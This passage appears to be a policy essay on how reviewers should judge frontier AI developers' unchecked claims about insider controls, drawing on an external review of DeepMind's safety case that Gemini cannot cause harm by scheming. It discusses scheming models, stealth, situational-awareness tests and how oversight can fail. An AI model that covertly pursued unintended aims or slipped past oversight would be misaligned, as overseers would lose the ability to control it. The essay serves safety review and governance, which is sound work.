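A compound claim needs evidence for every part. If a developer says it restricts and monitors access to its weights but provides excellent evidence only about the restrictions, a reader can easily believe the claim about monitoring too.

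### Penalties, precise wording and admitted failures

A penalty for false statements makes attestations better evidence, but it deters only developers that know their controls are failing. Suppose that half the developers with failing controls don't know it, and attest as readily as those with working controls. Even if the penalty deterred every deliberate lie, developers with working controls would be at most twice as likely to attest as those with failing controls. An attestation could then raise a reviewer's confidence that the controls work from 50% to about 67% at most. Auditors' first tests of US companies suggest that this kind of ignorance is common.

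Precise wording guards against ignorance as well as dishonesty. Almost any developer can say that it "tightly controls" access. A statement that nine people could approve copies of the weights on June 30, and that none could make a copy alone, is wrong if a tenth person could approve one. Somebody would have to count the approvers before signing it, and might find a problem while doing so. Not every company does that work, as MORSECORP's score shows.

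A record of admitted failures can make a developer's later statements more believable. If a company usually publishes its failures, a report of none suggests that it found none. But the admissions are also evidence that its controls fail, so they should lower a reviewer's trust in those controls. Anthropic similarly raised its own estimate of the risk when it disclosed its contractor failures. A cynical company could admit a few harmless failures to appear candid, so an outsider should compare some of the published incidents with the internal list.

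The size of these effects is a guess. A regulator could measure some of them by auditing developers and counting how many of their statements of each kind were true.

### The case for giving unchecked claims no weight

A reviewer could ignore every claim that nobody outside the company has checked. In the example she would lose little by doing so, because the attestation changed her estimate by only five percentage points. It would also keep her from counting the same assurance several times when it appears in a policy, a risk report and an interview. Developers would have a reason to pay for outside checks, since nothing else would count. A safety case starts from the presumption that a system is unsafe, so it seems reasonable to count uncertainty about a developer's staff against the developer.

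One objection is that five percentage points is still more than nothing. A specific statement that could lead to a heavy fine deserves more credit than a slogan, and a strict rule would treat them alike. Developers might also publish less if their statements earned them no credit. That would be a loss, because regulators, whistleblowers and auditors use published claims to judge a company's conduct. No reviewer can check everything, and even an auditor who takes permissions directly from the software assumes that the software reports them correctly.

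How much weight an unchecked claim deserves depends on what is at stake. For an ordinary business decision, a precise statement that carries legal risk for the developer if false may be enough. If a false claim could contribute to a catastrophe, a reviewer should not count the claim in favor of approval until it has been checked. She should still use it to decide what to test, and should hold the developer to it later. She should also give weight to unchecked admissions that hurt the developer's case.

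### Assurance 2.0 and the DeepMind review

A reviewer who declines to rely on a claim needs a way to record her doubt and what would resolve it. Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, uses "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim or a step in the argument might be wrong, such as "The two-person rule may not cover backups". The developer must show that a defeater is mistaken, fix the problem, or openly accept the risk. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), if an investigation upholds the defeater, the part of the argument it attacks counts as unsupported.

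Some doubts always remain, and Bloomfield and Rushby sort them into three levels. Significant doubts carry too much risk to accept, so the developer must remove or reduce them. Minor doubts are tolerable individually but could add up. Negligible doubts are tolerable even in large numbers. A single well-documented exception to an access rule might be minor, for example, but 200 of them probably wouldn't be. The review ends with a "sentencing statement", in which the reviewers give their judgement, explain why the evidence is sufficient, and say what evidence could have proved the case wrong.

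In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues tried the method on a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Six people each worked on it for about one day a week over three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and was able to comment on a draft, but otherwise the reviewers worked from public documents.

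DeepMind argued that Gemini could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. To cause such harm, a model would need some awareness of its own situation and as much stealth as the stealthiest humans. DeepMind cited tests suggesting that Gemini lacked these abilities.

DeepMind's argument about its model rests partly on the claim that insiders under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they do. DeepMind reasoned that a model under similar oversight would need the same skill. The reviewers found only a short paragraph in support, although DeepMind had labelled the evidence "threat modelling and examples". The paragraph did not describe who would review the model's work, who could approve its actions, or who could stop it. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment"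 meant DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

They offered two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, ordinary controls let the changes through without anyone needing stealth.

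The CrowdStrike case is the better of the two. Its estimated cost in the UK alone was at least $2 billion, while Knight's loss was below the $1 billion threshold the reviewers had set for severe financial harm. Both were accidents, so they don't show how well oversight works against someone who intends harm. But if an honest mistake can get past oversight and cause that much damage, a deliberate act probably could too.

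The review also shows the danger of counting similar evidence several times. Nine of DeepMind's 11 tests of situational awareness checked much the same thing: whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file. The reviewers estimated that the 11 tests amounted to about three distinct ones. A reviewer of insider controls could make the same mistake by counting a policy, a certificate and a management interview as separate evidence when all three repeat one person's description.

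For each claim, Barrett and colleagues asked whether the evidence was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They answered in words, from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation", because they considered the probabilities too subjective, and the pieces of evidence too closely related, for exact numbers. The two reviewers who did this found the exercise valuable but its outputs not directly useful. The same caution applies to any calculation like the one above, which is better for comparing kinds of evidence than for producing a score.

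DeepMind may not have meant the document to justify a release. The reviewers could not tell whether it had contributed to any deployment decision or was exploratory research, so they judged it by the stricter standard. They also set out to prove the system unsafe, to counter the developer's bias. One of the reviewers, Bloomfield, co-created the method, so their favourable view of it deserves some caution. But readers can check their main complaint about organisational evidence against DeepMind's published argument. DeepMind acknowledged that economic pressure might weaken oversight, but its safety case named no governance structure or commitment to prevent this.

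### A procedure for reviewers

1. List every claim about the organisation that the safety case needs, including those it only implies. Word each one so that a specific finding could prove it wrong.
2. Note who outside the company has checked each claim, how, and when.
3. Remove each unchecked claim in turn and see whether the rest of the argument still supports the conclusion. Then remove all the unchecked claims together.
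4. If the case no longer stands, specify the evidence that would restore the claim and require it before approval.
5. If the developer can't or won't provide that evidence, restrict the approval to what the case supports without the claim.
6. Record the doubts that remain and the changes that would reopen the review.

Removing unchecked claims one at a time can understate how much a developer's case depends on them, because one claim may be the backup for another. Suppose a developer says that nobody acting alone can copy the weights, and that its monitors would catch anyone who did. The case may survive the loss of either claim but not both.

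The reviewer can use a rough calculation to judge how much a doubt matters. In Buhl and colleagues' imaginary safety case, the target is a yearly chance of a mass-casualty event below one in ten million. Assume an 18% chance that the insider controls don't work, as in the example after a successful audit, and a one in 10,000 chance each year that an insider tries to cause such an event. If he would succeed whenever the controls failed, the risk from insiders would be about one in 56,000 a year, or 180 times the target. These inputs are guesses, but they suggest that a case with this much doubt about the company would miss the target even if the tests of the model were perfect.

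A restriction should match the gap in the evidence. If nobody has checked who can run versions of the model without safeguards, the reviewer might approve the public service but require the developer to delete those versions or move them to a system that an auditor has examined. If the evidence is sound but likely to go out of date, she might approve the model for three months. Restrictions can't make up for every gap. Limiting what customers may do doesn't make a stolen copy safe, so the reviewer may have to refuse approval until somebody tests the controls on the weights.

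One round of the DeepMind review took about four person-months, and the reviewers had no access to the company's systems. Barrett and colleagues say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents before analysing the rest. Reviewers of insider controls should probably take this approach, because a developer that can't list who has access to its weights isn't ready for a longer review.

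### Evidence for each kind of claim

| Kind of claim | Evidence to request | Channel that can supply it | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access restrictions | A count, taken from the systems themselves, of accounts that can copy or change the weights; the result of an attempted copy from an ordinary account | Outside auditor or embedded evaluator | Storage that nobody listed, or a way to copy without leaving a record |
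| Logging and monitoring | The share of staged misuse that monitors catch, the time until someone responds, and the number of alerts that people read | Inspector who chooses the test and its date | Misuse unlike the tests, or an administrator who can edit the logs |
| Approval and governance | Every exception and refused request, with the rank of the person who asked; who can dismiss the approver | Auditor who reports to outside directors, or a regulator that can demand documents | Spoken orders, or directors who won't oppose the chief executive |
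| Culture | The number and outcome of staff concerns, what later happened to those who raised them, and private interviews | Whistleblower channels, and interviews by an outsider | Staff who are afraid to speak or don't know that anything is wrong |

No single channel can check every claim. Whistleblowers may know about a spoken order but not how many people can access a backup. An auditor can count accounts much more easily than she can tell whether an engineer would refuse an order. Some claims also need deeper checks than others, and claims about leaders need the higher AI Assurance Levels.

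Developers have promised less checking of their governance than of any other area. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' published commitments and found almost no commitments to internal audit. Microsoft scored highest on this, at 50%, because it subjects its framework to company procedures that include independent internal audit. OpenAI scored 50% on outside review because it required third parties to validate its security controls, but it had not committed to an audit of whether it followed its own framework. The companies may do more than they had promised, and some have since made new promises, including those in the White House Accord.

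Developers could also pay people to disprove their claims. In November 2026 OpenAI raised its maximum reward for reporting an exceptional security flaw to $172,000, including bonuses, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. A developer could offer a similar sum to any employee who showed, using a decoy file, how to copy the weights without approval. This might tempt engineers to create flaws and report them, so the company would need to check who had introduced each one. But the reward would give staff a reason to report loopholes they would otherwise just use when in a hurry.

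### Confidential figures for regulators

Publishing much of this evidence would help a thief. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from IAPS, proposes that developers put information on insider threats in a confidential annex for regulators, separate from the report on their models' own misbehaviour. The guide organises the evidence around whether an insider has the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm.

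For means, a developer would report how much more its internal models could help someone build a weapon than public models could, and whether the internal models refuse harmful requests from staff. For motive, it would describe its background checks and report security violations, including those where no one meant harm. It would also report how many people had been flagged for concerning behaviour, as far as employment and privacy law allow.

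The figures on opportunity would be the most useful. They include roughly how many employees and contractors can query a model, fine-tune it or reach its weights, and how many have access to versions with weaker safeguards. The developer would also describe its logging and approval rules and report the results of break-in tests that simulate an insider, including an insider helped by a foreign intelligence service.

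The guide suggests an update every three months, or within 14 days if something invalidates the safety case. A regulator could then notice if the number of people with access to the weights had tripled since the spring. It could also ask why one developer needs to give 300 people access when another manages with 30. Under the guide, a developer that leaves out a type of evidence should explain why, so that the regulator can tell a deliberate omission from an oversight.

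The law requires much less. California's and New York's acts give developers wide discretion over what these reports contain. The EU's code of practice is more specific and requires signatories to describe all their security measures to the AI Office. The guide acknowledges that its recommendations on insiders go beyond current practice.

The annex would still be the company's own account. Its figures are more useful than a published policy because they are specific enough for an auditor to recount. A regulator could have a few recounted each year without warning. Some figures are easy to misread. For example, a company might report no security violations because it is disciplined or because it doesn't look for them. If a serious breach occurs at a company whose annex looked good, the regulator should trust the rest of the annex less. The guide makes that point about controls on AI models,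 but it applies equally to controls on people.

An agency that collects every developer's weak points becomes an attractive target for spies, so it should keep the annexes off its ordinary network and limit who can open them. Because the annexes are confidential, the public also can't tell whether the regulator understands them or acts on them. The agency could publish how many deficiencies it found and how many of them developers had fixed, without naming the deficiencies.

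### When the executive who signs is the suspect

The example assumed that developers with failing controls were somewhat less likely to attest than the others. That assumption fails if the claim is "our controls would stop the chief executive" and the chief executive signs it. An honest chief executive would sign because he believes the claim, and a dishonest one would sign because refusing would attract attention. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, so the signature should barely change the reviewer's mind.

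A reviewer should therefore separate claims about what stops the staff from claims about what stops the signatory. A chief executive's statement may be some evidence that engineers need approval to copy the weights, but it is no evidence about whether he could have that rule suspended. Signatures from people he can dismiss add little, because those people may fear him or may have received the same false explanation. The guide's list of insider indicators doesn't mention executives separately, so a regulator that adopted it should also ask about exceptions granted at a senior person's request.

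A reviewer can object that a safety case would fail if the chief executive were dishonest without believing that he is. Most chief executives are presumably not planning to misuse their models, and some will resent the suspicion, but any of them might be replaced by someone the reviewer knows nothing about.

Until developers can meet the "treaty-grade" standard that Brundage and colleagues set for the top AI Assurance Level, a reviewer should look for evidence that the executive cannot easily control. The developer could immediately send copies of its access logs to an outside body, so that nobody at the company could delete them later. The second approver for copying weights could be someone only the outside directors can dismiss. Those directors could hire the auditor, receive her report without management present, and ask her to interview the administrators who would have to carry out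 an improper order.

The directors could also test the control by having a senior executive tell an administrator to skip the approval for a decoy file, then seeing whether the administrator refuses and reports the order. They would have to keep the date from the chief executive, who could otherwise warn the administrator, much as supervisors at Y-12 passed the inspectors' questions to their guards. A refusal would show that the administrator could resist one order from one executive. That would not be enough for the safety case, but it would be far stronger evidence than a signature.

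The chief executive should still sign the statement, because a prosecutor could use it against him if it were false. That may deter a leader who expects to remain subject to the law, but it gives little protection against one who hopes to use the model to put himself above the law.

If the directors depend on the chief executive and no outsider holds the logs, the reviewer has no good evidence about what would stop him. Under Assurance 2.0, she should treat this as a significant doubt, which the developer must reduce before the case can support an approval. If a regulator or board approves anyway, it should state plainly that the approval assumes the chief executive is honest.
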